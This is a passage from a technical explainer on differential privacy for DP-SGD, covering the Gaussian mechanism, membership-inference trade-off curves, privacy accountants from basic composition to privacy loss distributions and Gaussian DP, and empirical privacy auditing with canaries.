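C cancels out because it sets both the largest contribution a sample can make and the scale of the noise, so doubling C makes the attacker's task no easier or harder. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* proves that, for any function, adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ times the function's sensitivity gives a privacy guarantee that depends only on σ. *Lap2* (2026) likewise describes clipping as separate from privacy accounting in DP-SGD. A sample whose gradient is shorter than C moves the mean by less than 1, in units of C, and is harder to detect.

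### The best attack on one step

The best attack is the likelihood ratio test described in the previous section. For an observed number x, the ratio is

exp((2x − 1)/(2σ²))

It increases with x, so the best attack answers "member" when x is above some threshold t. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard Gaussian variable, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, is below z, and let Φ⁻¹ be the inverse of this function. Without the target, x exceeds t with probability

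FPR = Φ(−t/σ), so t = −σ · Φ⁻¹(FPR)

With the target, the mean is 1, and x exceeds t with probability

TPR = Φ((1 − t)/σ) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + 1/σ)

Dong, Roth and Su (2019) give the same curve in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, written in terms of the FNR. The table shows its TPR for three noise multipliers, with the ratio of TPR to FPR in brackets:

| FPR | σ = 2 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
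| 10% | 21.7% (2.2) | 38.9% (3.9) | 76.4% (7.6) |
| 1% | 3.4% (3.4) | 9.2% (9.2) | 37.2% (37) |
| 0.1% | 0.48% (4.8) | 1.8% (18) | 13.8% (138) |
| 0.01% | 0.064% (6.4) | 0.33% (33) | 4.3% (428) |

At σ = 1, an attacker who accepts an FPR of 1% finds 9.2% of members. At an FPR of 0.1%, the attacker finds 1.8%, but the ratio of TPR to FPR doubles from about 9 to 18.

Dong and colleagues describe this kind of protection by the shift μ = 1/σ. They consider a μ of 0.5 reasonably private and a μ of 1 borderline. At μ = 3 they see almost no privacy, since an attacker can keep both the FPR and the FNR to about 7%. These judgements apply to everything a procedure releases, so for DP-SGD, μ must account for all the steps and the random choice of batches.

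### Why Gaussian noise needs δ

The ratio of TPR to FPR never exceeds e^ε under randomised response, but it has no maximum under Gaussian noise. At σ = 1, an observation of x = 3 is about 12 times as probable with the target as without it, and an observation of x = 6 is about 245 times as probable. For any ε, the ratio exceeds e^ε when x is large enough. Such observations are rare but possible, so Gaussian noise cannot satisfy any finite ε with δ = 0.

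The logarithm of this ratio is called the privacy loss. Under Gaussian noise, the privacy loss is itself Gaussian (Balle and Wang, 2018, *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*). With the target present, its mean here is 1/(2σ²) and its standard deviation is 1/σ. At σ = 1 these are 0.5 and 1, so the loss exceeds 1 in about 31% of runs and exceeds 3 in about 0.6%.

δ allows for these rare large losses. The ratio limit, TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ, has to hold for every attack, so the smallest possible δ is the largest value of TPR − e^ε · FPR that any attack reaches. To maximise this difference, an attack should answer "member" exactly when the observation is more than e^ε times as probable with the target, that is, when x is above εσ² + 1/2. Putting this threshold into the formulas for the TPR and FPR gives

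δ = Φ(1/(2σ) − εσ) − e^ε · Φ(−1/(2σ) − εσ)

Balle and Wang prove that Gaussian noise with multiplier σ satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if and only if δ is at least this large.

The same noise therefore satisfies infinitely many pairs of ε and δ. The table lists four of them for σ = 1, with the largest TPR that each pair allows:

| ε | Smallest δ | Largest TPR at FPR 1% | Largest TPR at FPR 0.1% |
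|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 15.4% | 13.0% |
| 2 | 0.021 | 9.5% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 0.0015 | 20.2% | 2.2% |
| 4.38 | 0.00001 | 80% | 8.0% |
| Best attack | | 9.2% | 1.8% |

Papers usually report a pair like the last one, with ε = 4.38 and δ = 10⁻⁵. That pair alone would allow a TPR of 80% at an FPR of 1%, but no attack on this step can exceed 9.2% at that FPR. Each pair gives two straight lines, each touching the true curve at one point. The ratio-limit line for ε = 2 touches it at an FPR of about 0.6%, so the ε = 2 pair is accurate near 1%. Dong and colleagues show that all the pairs together determine the curve exactly.

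As in Kifer and colleagues' example, δ differs from the probability that the privacy loss exceeds ε. For ε = 4.38, that probability is 5 in 100,000 when the target is present, five times δ.

The exact formula also gives a smaller σ for the same guarantee than the older formula, σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε, which applies only for ε below 1. For ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the older formula gives σ = 9.7 and the exact one gives about 7.0, which is roughly half the variance.

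### Later use of the model

The guarantee for the noisy sum also covers anything computed from it without using the training data again, a property called post-processing. Suppose an attacker sees only the result of such a computation and answers "member" when it falls in a set T. An attacker who saw the noisy sum itself could answer "member" for exactly the values that lead to results in T, with the same TPR and FPR. The limit on attacks that use the noisy sum therefore also applies to attacks that use the processed result.

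For this reason, the division by L and the parameter update do not weaken the privacy guarantee. The trainer can also replace the plain update with a more elaborate one, such as Adam, which uses running averages of past gradients and their squares to choose a separate step size for each parameter. *DP-MicroAdam* (Hudişteanu, Kalinin and Cyffers, 2025) modifies Adam to update only the parameters with the largest noisy gradients. Because the method uses only gradients that already contain noise, its privacy analysis is the same as for DP-SGD.

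The next training step uses the data again and reveals something more, so a privacy accountant has to add up the effect of all the steps. After the last step, the owner can publish the model, compress it, answer any number of queries with it or train it further on unrelated data without changing ε. *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* (Mokhtari, Kodeiri et al., 2026) describes such a model as safe to release without further privacy concerns. This is true only in the sense that release doesn't increase ε. If ε is large, the model may already reveal a great deal. If someone later trains the model without noise on the same private records, the original guarantee no longer covers the result.

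### What clipping and noise cost in accuracy

Clipping biases the gradient sum because it shortens some gradients and leaves others unchanged. In the example, the raw sum (9.5, 4.8) points about 27 degrees above the horizontal axis, while the clipped sum (1.7, 0.2) points about 7 degrees above it. Averaging over more batches does not remove this error. Clipping shortens the longest gradients most, and these often come from samples that the model finds difficult. *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning* (2025) measured how much of each class's gradient remained after clipping. Small clipping norms suppressed the gradients of the hardest classes most, and larger norms improved accuracy on those classes.

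A larger C also means more noise, since the standard deviation is σC. C doesn't affect ε, but it can greatly affect accuracy, so the trainer has to balance the bias from clipping against the noise.

Larger batches reduce the effect of the noise. The noise in the sum stays the same as the batch grows, so the noise in the average has a standard deviation of σC/L for each parameter. Across all the parameters of a large model, the noise can still be larger than the gradient. With σ = 1, C = 1, L = 1,000 and ten million parameters, the noise in the average has a length of about 3, while the average of the clipped gradients has a length of at most about 1. Training can still make progress because the noise is independent from step to step and partly cancels out, while the gradients tend to point in similar directions.

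Hudişteanu and colleagues trained an image classifier from scratch on CIFAR-10. With DP-SGD, its accuracy was 52.4% at ε = 2, 62.0% at ε = 4, 67.2% at ε = 6 and 71.0% at ε = 8, where ε covers the whole training run. Their method reached 71.4% at ε = 8. A direct private version of Adam reached only 65.5%, because the noise inflates Adam's running average of squared gradients and distorts its step sizes. On ImageNet (about 1.2 million photographs), they report 32.4% for DP-SGD at ε = 8, 38.1% for their method and 39.2% for the best earlier result.

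Ertan and van Dijk found a larger loss. They trained a different network on CIFAR-10 for 25 epochs (passes through the data), with and without clipping and noise:

| Batch size | σ | Accuracy without clipping or noise | Accuracy with DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.29 | 82.2% | 43.4% |
| 512 | 0.33 | 79.5% | 61.9% |
| 4,096 | 0.45 | 54.5% | 48.3% |

At a batch size of 128, this noise gives almost no formal protection because the run's ε is at least 219. With the same batch size, the accuracy of a text classifier trained on news articles fell from 91.4% to 82.6%.

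These results probably overstate the unavoidable loss of accuracy. Ertan and van Dijk kept most of the settings they had chosen for training without noise, and they say they weren't aiming for the best possible accuracy. Hudişteanu and colleagues reached 71.0% with a much stronger guarantee, ε = 8, so much of the fall to 43.4% must come from the small batches and the other settings. In the table, the drop in accuracy shrinks from 39 percentage points at a batch size of 128 to 6 at 4,096, even though the noise multiplier is higher. However, the largest batch allows so few updates in 25 epochs that even the model without noise reaches only 54.5%.

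The loss of accuracy is much smaller when the model has already learned from public data. Hudişteanu and colleagues took a network pretrained on ImageNet without privacy and trained it privately on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, with ε = 8. It reached 83.6% accuracy, against 90.5% without privacy. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 97.1% with privacy and 98.5% without.

The ε in these results applies only to the images used in the private stage. Mokhtari and colleagues also point out that public and private images in such experiments often look alike, because both ImageNet and CIFAR consist mostly of photographs of everyday objects. Medical images may have no close public equivalent, so this approach may work less well on them. They therefore recommend testing private training on chest X-rays and retinal photographs, and continuing to train on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet without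 pretraining to measure how far private training lags behind ordinary training.

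## How do thousands of steps add up to one epsilon?

DP-SGD repeats its noisy step thousands of times on the same data, and one ε has to cover all the steps. A privacy accountant computes this ε from the noise multiplier σ, the sampling probability q, the number of steps T and a chosen δ. The calculation does not use the trained model. Two accountants can give very different values of ε for the same run.

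In an example from Abadi and colleagues, q = 0.01, σ = 4, T = 10,000 (100 epochs) and δ = 10⁻⁵. Their accountant gives ε ≈ 1.26, while the best general theorem available at the time gave 9.34.

### How the losses add up

After each step, the attacker from the previous section extracts one number, which includes a contribution from the target's clipped gradient if the target was in the batch. Each step adds fresh noise, so the probability of the sequence of numbers is the product of the steps' probabilities, each conditioned on the earlier steps. The likelihood ratio for the run is the product of the steps' ratios, and its logarithm, the privacy loss, is the sum of the steps' losses.

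Later steps depend on the parameters that earlier steps produced. This does not change the calculation, because the attacker sees those parameters and can compute the target's gradient at each step. In the worst case, that gradient always has length C.

Suppose first that the target is in every batch. The loss in one step, with the target present, is Gaussian with mean 1/(2σ²) and standard deviation 1/σ. Over T steps the means and variances add up, so the total loss has mean T/(2σ²) and standard deviation √T/σ. A single step with noise multiplier σ/√T would give the same loss distribution. The shift μ grows from 1/σ for one step to √T/σ for T steps. In the example it would be 25, and Dong and colleagues consider a shift of 3 to give almost no privacy.

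### What a random batch hides

With Poisson subsampling, the target appears in only about 100 of the 10,000 batches. An attacker who knew which ones could ignore the rest, so μ would be √100/4 = 2.5. That attacker would still find 57% of members at an FPR of 1%.

The attacker does not know which batches contain the target, and this gives further protection. In each step, the attacker has to distinguish

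N(0, σ²) without the target from (1 − q)·N(0, σ²) + q·N(1, σ²) with it.

The second distribution is a mixture. Most of the time the target is not in the batch and the number is pure noise. The likelihood ratio for an observed number x is

1 + q · (exp((2x − 1)/(2σ²)) − 1)

At σ = 1, an observation of x = 3 is about 12 times as probable if the target is certainly in the batch as it is if the target is not. If the target is in the batch with probability q = 0.01, the ratio is only 1.11, because x = 3 is more likely to come from noise alone than from the target being in the batch. For x = 6, sampling reduces the ratio from 245 to 3.4. The ratio never falls below 1 − q, so no single step can give strong evidence that the target is absent from the training data.

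This reduction is called amplification by subsampling. In the example, it lowers μ from 2.5 to about 0.25, and the TPR at 1% FPR from 57% to 1.9%. The protection depends on keeping the batches secret and actually sampling them this way. Abadi and colleagues shuffled the data in practice but assumed independent sampling in their analysis, as many implementations still do.

A similar reduction applies to (ε, δ) pairs. Suppose that a step is (ε, δ)-differentially private for a record that is certainly in the batch. Let P₀ be the probability of some set of outputs when the target is not in the batch and P₁ the probability when it is. Then P₁ ≤ e^ε · P₀ + δ, so the mixture satisfies

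(1 − q) · P₀ + q · P₁ ≤ (1 + q(e^ε − 1)) · P₀ + qδ

The same limit holds with the two datasets swapped. Random sampling therefore turns the pair (ε, δ) into (ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)), qδ). For small ε, the new ε is close to qε.

### Basic and advanced composition

The simplest accountant gives each step one (ε, δ) pair and adds up the pairs. Under this rule, called basic composition, two procedures with pairs (ε₁, δ₁) and (ε₂, δ₂) together satisfy (ε₁ + ε₂, δ₁ + δ₂), even if the second procedure uses the first one's output.

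Suppose we divide half of the example's total δ equally among the steps. Each step then has a δ of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ after sampling, or 5 × 10⁻⁸ before it. At the δ before sampling, the exact formula for Gaussian noise gives ε ≈ 1.22, which sampling reduces to 0.0235. Over 10,000 steps, basic composition gives a total ε of 235, which is too large to give a meaningful guarantee.

Basic composition assumes that every step has the largest possible loss and that all the losses have the same sign. In reality, some steps make the target's presence look more likely and others less likely, so the losses partly cancel. Advanced composition, which Cynthia Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan proved in 2010, takes this into account. Gopi, Lee and Wutschitz (2021), in *Numerical Composition of Differential Privacy*, state it as follows. T uses of an (ε, δ)-private procedure satisfy (ε′, Tδ + δ′) for any δ′ above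 zero, with

ε′ = ε · √(2T · ln(1/δ′)) + T · ε · (e^ε − 1)

The first term describes the random fluctuation of the sum and grows with √T. The second term is a drift that grows with T but is small when ε is small. With ε = 0.0235 and δ′ set to the other half of δ, the two terms are 11.6 and 5.6, so ε′ is about 17.

This is higher than the 9.34 that Abadi and colleagues report, which seems to come from a shortcut. The older formula for Gaussian noise gives an ε of 1.46 per step before sampling. Multiplying this by q gives 0.0146, and advanced composition then gives 9.35. The shortcut is accurate only when the per-step ε before sampling is well below 1, so the comparison understated the older method's ε.

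Even an epsilon of 17 is far too high, because a single (ε, δ) pair gives very little information about a step. The theorem has to allow for a procedure whose privacy loss is +0.0235 or −0.0235 every time, as under randomised response, but the actual loss in a step has a standard deviation of only about 0.0025. Kairouz and colleagues found the best possible rule for combining identical pairs, but it can't recover the information the pairs leave out.

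### The moments accountant and Rényi differential privacy

The moments accountant of Abadi and colleagues uses more information about each step. For a range of positive λ, it tracks the average of e^(λ · loss) when the target is present. Large losses dominate this average when λ is large, so the averages together describe how often large losses occur. For each λ, the logarithms of the averages add up over the steps.

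In the example, the average for λ = 19 is 1.00124 per step. Its logarithm is 0.00124, so the total over 10,000 steps is 12.4. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a positive quantity can greatly exceed its average, then shows that the loss exceeds ε with probability at most

e^(12.4 − 19ε)

Setting this equal to δ = 10⁻⁵ gives ε = (12.4 + 11.5)/19 = 1.26, as Abadi and colleagues report. Other values of λ give slightly higher values of ε.

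The moments accountant's advantage over advanced composition grows with the length of training. After 400 epochs, the moments accountant gives an epsilon of 2.55, while Abadi and colleagues' version of advanced composition gives 24.22. Quadrupling the number of steps roughly doubles the moments accountant's epsilon, as expected for a sum that grows with √T.

Ilya Mironov's Rényi differential privacy (2017) restates the same information. It limits the Rényi divergence of order α between the output distributions P and Q on neighbouring datasets:

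D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) · ln E_Q[(P/Q)^α]

With α = λ + 1, the Rényi divergence of order α is the logarithm of the moments accountant's average, divided by λ. Rényi divergences add up over steps, which makes the accounting quick and simple.

The accountant loses accuracy at the end, when it converts the divergences into one (ε, δ) pair. In the example, the total loss is nearly Gaussian with mean 0.03 and standard deviation 0.25. It exceeds 1.26 with probability about 7 × 10⁻⁷, but Markov's inequality only shows that this probability is at most 10⁻⁵. Later conversion formulas are more accurate, but Bok (2026) notes in *Can Rényi Accountants Beat Lossless Accountants for DP-SGD?* that every such conversion loses some accuracy.

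### Privacy loss distributions

The most precise accountants track the full distribution of the privacy loss. The run's total loss is the sum of independent losses from each step, so convolving the single-step distributions gives the distribution for the whole run. That distribution determines the exact δ for any ε.

Gopi and colleagues do this numerically by cutting off extreme losses, rounding the rest to a fine grid and combining the steps with a fast Fourier transform. Their method also covers steps that depend on earlier outputs, and it gives upper and lower bounds on ε that are nearly equal. *Connect the Dots* (2022) adds that privacy loss distributions work even where the averages in a moments accountant are infinite.

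For the example, the exact ε is about 0.95, roughly a quarter below the 1.26 bound. Gopi and colleagues estimate that when tighter accounting reduces ε from 2 to 1, it can allow four times as many epochs within the same privacy budget.

| Method | What it keeps for each step | Main source of slack | ε in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic composition | One (ε, δ) pair | Ignores that losses cancel | 235 |
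| Advanced composition | One (ε, δ) pair | Treats every loss as the largest possible | 17 |
| Moments accountant, Rényi accounting | Averages of e^(λ · loss) | Conversion to (ε, δ) | 1.26 |
| Privacy loss distribution | The whole distribution of the loss | Rounding | 0.95 |

Bok found an exception to this order for training with fixed-size batches and replace-one neighbours. Any accountant needs a worst-case pair of distributions for each step. An accountant that keeps the whole distribution needs one pair that is the worst at every ε. No single natural pair meets this requirement here, so the accountant has to combine two, which exaggerates the loss. A Rényi accountant needs a worst case for only one α at a time, and Bok shows that a two-dimensional Gaussian mixture provides it. For some settings of q, σ and T, the Rényi accountant gives a smaller ε despite its lossy conversion. Both approaches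 give valid upper bounds, so a trainer can compute both and report the smaller.

### The Gaussian approximation

A sum of many small independent losses is approximately Gaussian, by the central limit theorem. Without the target, the likelihood ratio in one step has mean 1 and variance q²(e^(1/σ²) − 1). When q is small, the ratio is usually close to 1, and its logarithm has nearly the same variance. The total loss over T steps then behaves like the loss of a single Gaussian comparison with shift

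μ = q · √(T · (e^(1/σ²) − 1))

*Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) introduced this formula for DP-SGD with Poisson subsampling. *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD* (2026) obtains the same factor, e^(1/σ²) − 1, for a scheme that assigns each record to random steps.

In the example, μ = 0.01 × √(10,000 × 0.0645) ≈ 0.25. For large σ, μ is close to q√T/σ, so doubling σ roughly halves μ. As σ shrinks, μ exceeds q√T/σ by a growing margin. At σ = 4, μ is 2% larger than q√T/σ, at σ = 1 it is 31% larger, and at σ = 0.5 it is 3.7 times as large.

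The formula is an approximation and can understate the privacy loss. Dong and colleagues prove that the Gaussian limit holds as T grows and q√T approaches a constant, with an error that shrinks as 1/√T. The approximation is poor when σ is small, because a few steps then contribute most of the privacy loss.

Take one epoch with q = 0.001, T = 1,000 and σ = 0.5. The target joins one batch on average, and in that batch its gradient is twice as long as the standard deviation of the noise. The formula gives μ = 0.23. Now consider an attack that answers "member" whenever any one of the 1,000 numbers exceeds a high threshold. It is not the best possible attack, but it already exceeds the approximate limit:

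| FPR | Highest TPR according to the approximation | TPR of the simple attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.39% |
| 0.01% | 0.024% | 0.079% |

The error is largest at the low FPRs that matter most for membership inference. Gopi and colleagues also found that, with q = 0.001, σ = 0.8 and δ = 10⁻⁷, the Gaussian approximation gave an ε well below the true value, while the Rényi accountant gave one well above it. The 2019 paper suggested using the approximation to train with less noise for the same ε, and gave an example with σ = 0.7. At such a low σ, part of the noise reduction may be possible only because the approximation underestimates ε.

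### One curve for the whole run

The Gaussian approximation works well in the example, where σ is 4 and the target joins about 100 batches. It therefore gives almost the exact trade-off curve for the run, with a highest possible TPR of Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + 0.25). The table compares it with the limits that follow from the two published values of ε:

| FPR | Best attack on the run | Limit from ε = 1.26 | Limit from ε = 9.34 |
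|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.2% | 35.3% | 99.99% |
| 1% | 1.9% | 3.5% | 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 0.23% | 0.35% | 99.99% |
| 0.01% | 0.027% | 0.036% | 99.99% |

All three columns describe the same training run. A reader who knew only the epsilon of 9.34 would conclude that an attacker might identify nearly every member without error.

Even the exact pair, ε = 0.95 at δ = 10⁻⁵, limits the TPR to 2.6% at an FPR of 1%, while the true limit is 1.9%. The pair is loose there because its ratio-limit line touches the trade-off curve at an FPR of about 0.006%. A pair that was accurate near an FPR of 1% would have ε ≈ 0.56 and δ ≈ 0.0016, and nobody would report such a large δ.

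The gap is wider for runs with less privacy. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) recalculated the privacy guarantee of a 2022 run in which Soham De and colleagues trained an image classifier to 81.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a published ε of 8. At an FPR of 10%, the run's trade-off curve limits the TPR to 61%, while the (ε, δ) pair at δ = 10⁻⁵ alone would allow 99.95%.

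### Bounding membership inference directly

If membership inference is the only concern, the trainer can skip ε and calculate the attacker's largest advantage from σ, q and T. *Optimal Membership Inference Bounds for Adaptive Composition of Sampled Gaussian Mechanisms* (Mahloujifar, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2022) proves that the advantage against DP-SGD is at most the total variation distance between the distributions of two sets of T independent numbers, one drawn from N(0, σ²) and the other from the mixture above. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

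The proof removes the dependence between steps one step at a time. Given the earlier steps, the last step's outputs with and without the target are no easier to tell apart than the worst-case pair, N(0, σ²) and the mixture. The proof replaces the last step with a draw from this pair, which does not depend on the other steps, and moves it to the front. After T repetitions, only independent draws remain. The bound cannot be improved, because an attacker reaches it when the target's gradient has the maximum length clipping allows in every step.

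The total variation distance has no simple formula, so Mahloujifar and colleagues estimate it by sampling. In one DP-SGD setting with ε = 4, they found a largest advantage of about 0.36, compared with about 0.97 under Humphries and colleagues' general limit. In the example from Abadi and colleagues, where ε = 1.26, the largest advantage is about 0.10 and the general limit is 0.56. Low accuracy against a DP-SGD model therefore doesn't show that an attack is weak, because the best possible attack may not do much better.

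Cherubin, Köpf and colleagues (2024), in *Closed-Form Bounds for DP-SGD against Record-level Inference*, replace the mixture with a single Gaussian to obtain a formula. For replace-one neighbours, the advantage is at most about

erf(q√T/(√2 · σ))

where erf is the error function, a rescaled version of Φ. This gives 0.20 for the example, about twice the add-or-remove figure, as expected when a replaced gradient can move the sum by 2C. The formula takes almost no time to evaluate, so a trainer can try out many settings. To keep the accuracy of attacks below 51% over 5,000 steps, for example, q can be at most about 0.00035 · σ.

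The theorem behind the formula also has an error term that grows with √(qT)/σ, and Cherubin and colleagues do not state its constant. In the example √(qT)/σ is 2.5, so the theorem alone guarantees little. But in their numerical checks, with q = 0.001 and σ of at least 1, the formula's result differed from that of a privacy loss distribution by at most 0.01 over 50 epochs and by about 0.02 over 100. They advise against using the formula for σ below 1.

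Cherubin and colleagues also show that the TPR can be at most the FPR plus the advantage. In one of their settings, this limit is 3.8% at an FPR of 1%, while the exact trade-off curve gives 1.2%.

### Reporting μ instead of ε

Gomez and colleagues propose that papers report a single μ for the whole run. A procedure is μ-Gaussian differentially private if distinguishing its outputs on any two neighbouring datasets is at least as hard as distinguishing N(0, 1) from N(μ, 1). They compute the run's trade-off curve with a numerical accountant instead of the approximation above, then find the smallest μ whose Gaussian curve lies nowhere above it. This μ can overstate the attacker's power but never understate it.

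One argument for the change is that ε values are comparable only at the same δ, and papers usually choose δ based on dataset size. Gaussian noise with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ has μ = 1.26, while noise with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵ has μ = 1.31. The first is more private despite its larger ε.

A run with a given μ has the same error rates as a single step with σ = 1/μ, so the previous section's table of TPRs for σ = 2, 1 and 0.5 also applies to runs with μ = 0.5, 1 and 2. The largest advantage at these values of μ is 0.20, 0.38 and 0.68. At δ = 10⁻⁵, ε = 2 corresponds to a μ of about 0.5, ε = 4 to about 0.9 and ε = 10 to 2.

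A single number can describe the run well only if the run's true curve is nearly Gaussian. Gomez and colleagues measure the fit by its regret, which is how far the true curve would have to move down and to the left to lie below the Gaussian one. If the regret is below 0.01, the reported μ overstates the largest advantage by at most two percentage points. They found that DP-SGD with Poisson subsampling has regret below 0.01 whenever σ is at least 2 and training has at least 400 steps. For the CIFAR-10 run above, μ is 1.57 and the regret is about 0.001.

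The proposal's regret threshold of 0.01 does not by itself ensure a good fit at low FPRs, because 0.01 is small next to an advantage of 0.4 but large next to a TPR of 0.2%. To check the fit there, Gomez and colleagues plot the curves on logarithmic axes, and the curves agree closely for the runs they tested. A Gaussian curve fits randomised response badly, because randomised response has a maximum ratio of TPR to FPR and a Gaussian does not. A procedure that exposes a record completely with a small probability has no finite μ. For such cases, Gomez and colleagues recommend reporting the full curve or the tightest guarantee available.

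### A lower limit on the noise

Accountants start from σ and compute the protection. Ertan and van Dijk ask how small σ can be before the protection must fail. They consider one epoch of shuffled training, in which the trainer permutes the data and divides it into M batches, so each record appears in exactly one of them. They prove that at least one of two statements holds:

σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln M), or κ ≥ (1/√8) · (1 − 1/√(4π ln M))

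Here κ is the largest distance between the trade-off curve and the diagonal for random guessing. It equals the largest advantage divided by √2, so it is at most 0.71.

The proof uses a simple attack. The attacker has M noisy numbers, and if the target is present, exactly one of them is shifted upwards by 1/σ, measured in standard deviations of the noise. The attacker answers "member" if the largest number exceeds 1/σ. When the target is present, the shifted number exceeds 1/σ half the time, so the TPR is at least 50%. A false positive occurs when noise alone exceeds 1/σ. The largest of M noise values is typically no more than about √(2 ln M), so if 1/σ is at least that large, false positives are rare, with an FPR of at most 1/√(4π ln M).

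For CIFAR-10 with batches of 128, M is 390 and the lower limit on σ is 0.29. If σ is below this limit, an attacker can achieve a TPR of at least 50% at an FPR of at most 12%. The limit falls very slowly as M grows, to 0.24 for 5,000 batches and 0.17 for 23 million. Poisson subsampling gives the same limit on σ but a slightly smaller κ, because about 37% of records are never sampled in an epoch.

Meeting the limit does not make training private, because the theorem only identifies a range of σ that certainly fails. Ertan and van Dijk calculate that with σ at the limit for CIFAR-10, ε is at least 19.5 after one epoch (at δ = 2 × 10⁻⁵) and at least 104 after ten.

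It also does not show that private models must be inaccurate, although the paper's title and abstract suggest a general conflict between privacy and accuracy. Typical private training already uses far more noise than the limit requires. The example from Abadi and colleagues uses σ = 4, while the limit requires only 0.33. The CIFAR-10 run with 81.4% accuracy used σ = 9.4, about 30 times the σ at which Ertan and van Dijk's network reached 43.4%. The more accurate run used batches of about 16,000 images instead of 128, so the noise in its average gradient was a quarter as large relative to the clipping norm, and it trained for about 650 epochs instead of 25.

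The theorem assumes the strongest attacker, who sees every update, knows the other records' gradients and tests a record whose gradient reaches the clipping norm. Ertan and van Dijk present the result as a limitation of this attacker model rather than of DP-SGD, and leave training over several epochs as an open problem. An attacker who sees only the final model might do much worse, but this is hard to prove. Bok notes that the existing proofs need restrictive assumptions, such as a convex loss function, which neural networks do not satisfy. Cherubin and colleagues tried and failed to derive a tighter limit for such attackers.

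## How is an attack's success turned into a measured lower bound on epsilon?

An accountant calculates an upper bound on ε from the training settings. A privacy audit gives a lower bound by experiment: the auditor attacks the training procedure, measures the attack's TPR and FPR, and works out which values of ε those rates rule out. Solving the ratio limit, TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ, for ε gives

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR)

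The mirror limit gives

ε ≥ ln((1 − FPR − δ)/FNR)

Both inequalities hold, so the auditor can use whichever gives the larger lower bound on ε. For an attack with a TPR of 20% and an FPR of 1%, the ratio limit gives a lower bound of 3.0, while the mirror limit gives only 0.2. The mirror limit helps only when the attack misses very few members. Both formulas need the attack's true rates, but an auditor has only counts from a limited number of training runs.

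### The standard audit

Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, set out a procedure for DP-SGD that many later audits follow:

1. Choose a dataset D′ and a canary, which is a record made to be easy to detect. D is D′ with the canary added.
2. Train n models on D and n on D′, with fresh random batches and noise each time.
3. Give each model a score, such as the negative of its loss on the canary.
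4. Fix a threshold without looking at the scores that will be counted.
5. Count the scores above the threshold. Those from models trained on D are hits, and those from models trained on D′ are false alarms.
6. Calculate a lower confidence limit for the TPR and an upper one for the FPR, and put these limits into the formula.

Differential privacy covers every pair of neighbouring datasets, so the auditor may choose the pair that is easiest to tell apart. Jagielski and colleagues designed canaries that still work after clipping because they push the model's parameters in the direction that varies least from run to run, where even a small push is detectable. The researchers also planted several copies of the canary at once. Using k copies has a larger effect on the model, but group privacy then allows a ratio of up to e^(kε), so the auditor has to divide the logarithm of the measured ratio by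 k.

Auditors usually use Clopper-Pearson confidence limits, which come directly from the binomial distribution. Suppose an auditor trains 1,000 models on each side and counts 200 hits and 10 false alarms. The upper limit for the FPR is 1.83%, the rate at which only 2.5% of audits would produce 10 or fewer false alarms. The lower limit for the TPR is 17.6%, the rate at which only 2.5% of audits would produce 200 or more hits. Each limit fails with probability at most 2.5%, so both hold with probability at least 95%.

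The raw ratio of 20 gives an estimate of ε = 3.0, but the ratio of the two limits is only 9.6, which gives ε ≥ 2.26. The audit therefore refutes a claim of ε = 2 at 95% confidence. It does not refute a claim of ε = 3, but it does not confirm it either, because a better attack might have had a higher ratio. The 95% confidence means that if many auditors followed this procedure, at most 5% of them would report a bound above the true ε.

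### How many runs an audit needs

The table shows how the bound changes with the number of runs when the rates stay at 20% and 1%. The last column gives the bound for a perfect attack, which makes no errors.

| Runs on each side | Hits | False alarms | Lower bound on ε | Bound for a perfect attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 1 | 0.84 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 10 | 2.26 | 5.6 |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 100 | 2.76 | 7.9 |
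| 100,000 | 20,000 | 1,000 | 2.92 | 10.2 |

With 1,000 runs and no false alarms, the true FPR could be as high as 0.37%, so the audit cannot prove a lower bound on ε above about 5.6, even if the procedure publishes its training data. Jagielski and colleagues give an example in which a perfect attack over 500 runs yields a lower bound of 4.54 at 99% confidence. Refuting a claim of ε = 8 this way takes at least 11,000 runs on each side.

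*Unleashing the Power of Randomization in Auditing Differentially Private ML* (2023) reports that standard audits require training thousands to hundreds of thousands of models. Other kinds of interval need fewer models. Santiago Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues calculate a Bayesian interval for ε from both error rates, and Fred Lu and colleagues put an interval on the ratio of the rates. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) cautions that a Bayesian interval describes uncertainty differently, and that the ratio interval may not be valid when δ is above zero.

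### Using the shape of the noise

Nasr and colleagues save far more runs by using what they know about DP-SGD. The standard audit makes no assumption about the training procedure, so it has to observe the rare outcomes that determine ε at a small δ. If the trade-off curve is Gaussian, a single point on it determines the rest, and common outcomes are enough to estimate μ. The formula is

μ ≥ Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR) − Φ⁻¹(FNR)

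with upper confidence limits in place of both rates. For the 200 hits and 10 false alarms above, it gives μ ≥ 1.16, which corresponds to ε ≥ 5.2 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The same counts certified only 2.26 without the assumption.

The larger bound is valid only if the curve is Gaussian. For example, randomised response with ε = 3 allows an attack with a TPR of 20% and an FPR of 1%. An auditor who assumed a Gaussian curve would wrongly conclude from those rates that ε was above 5.

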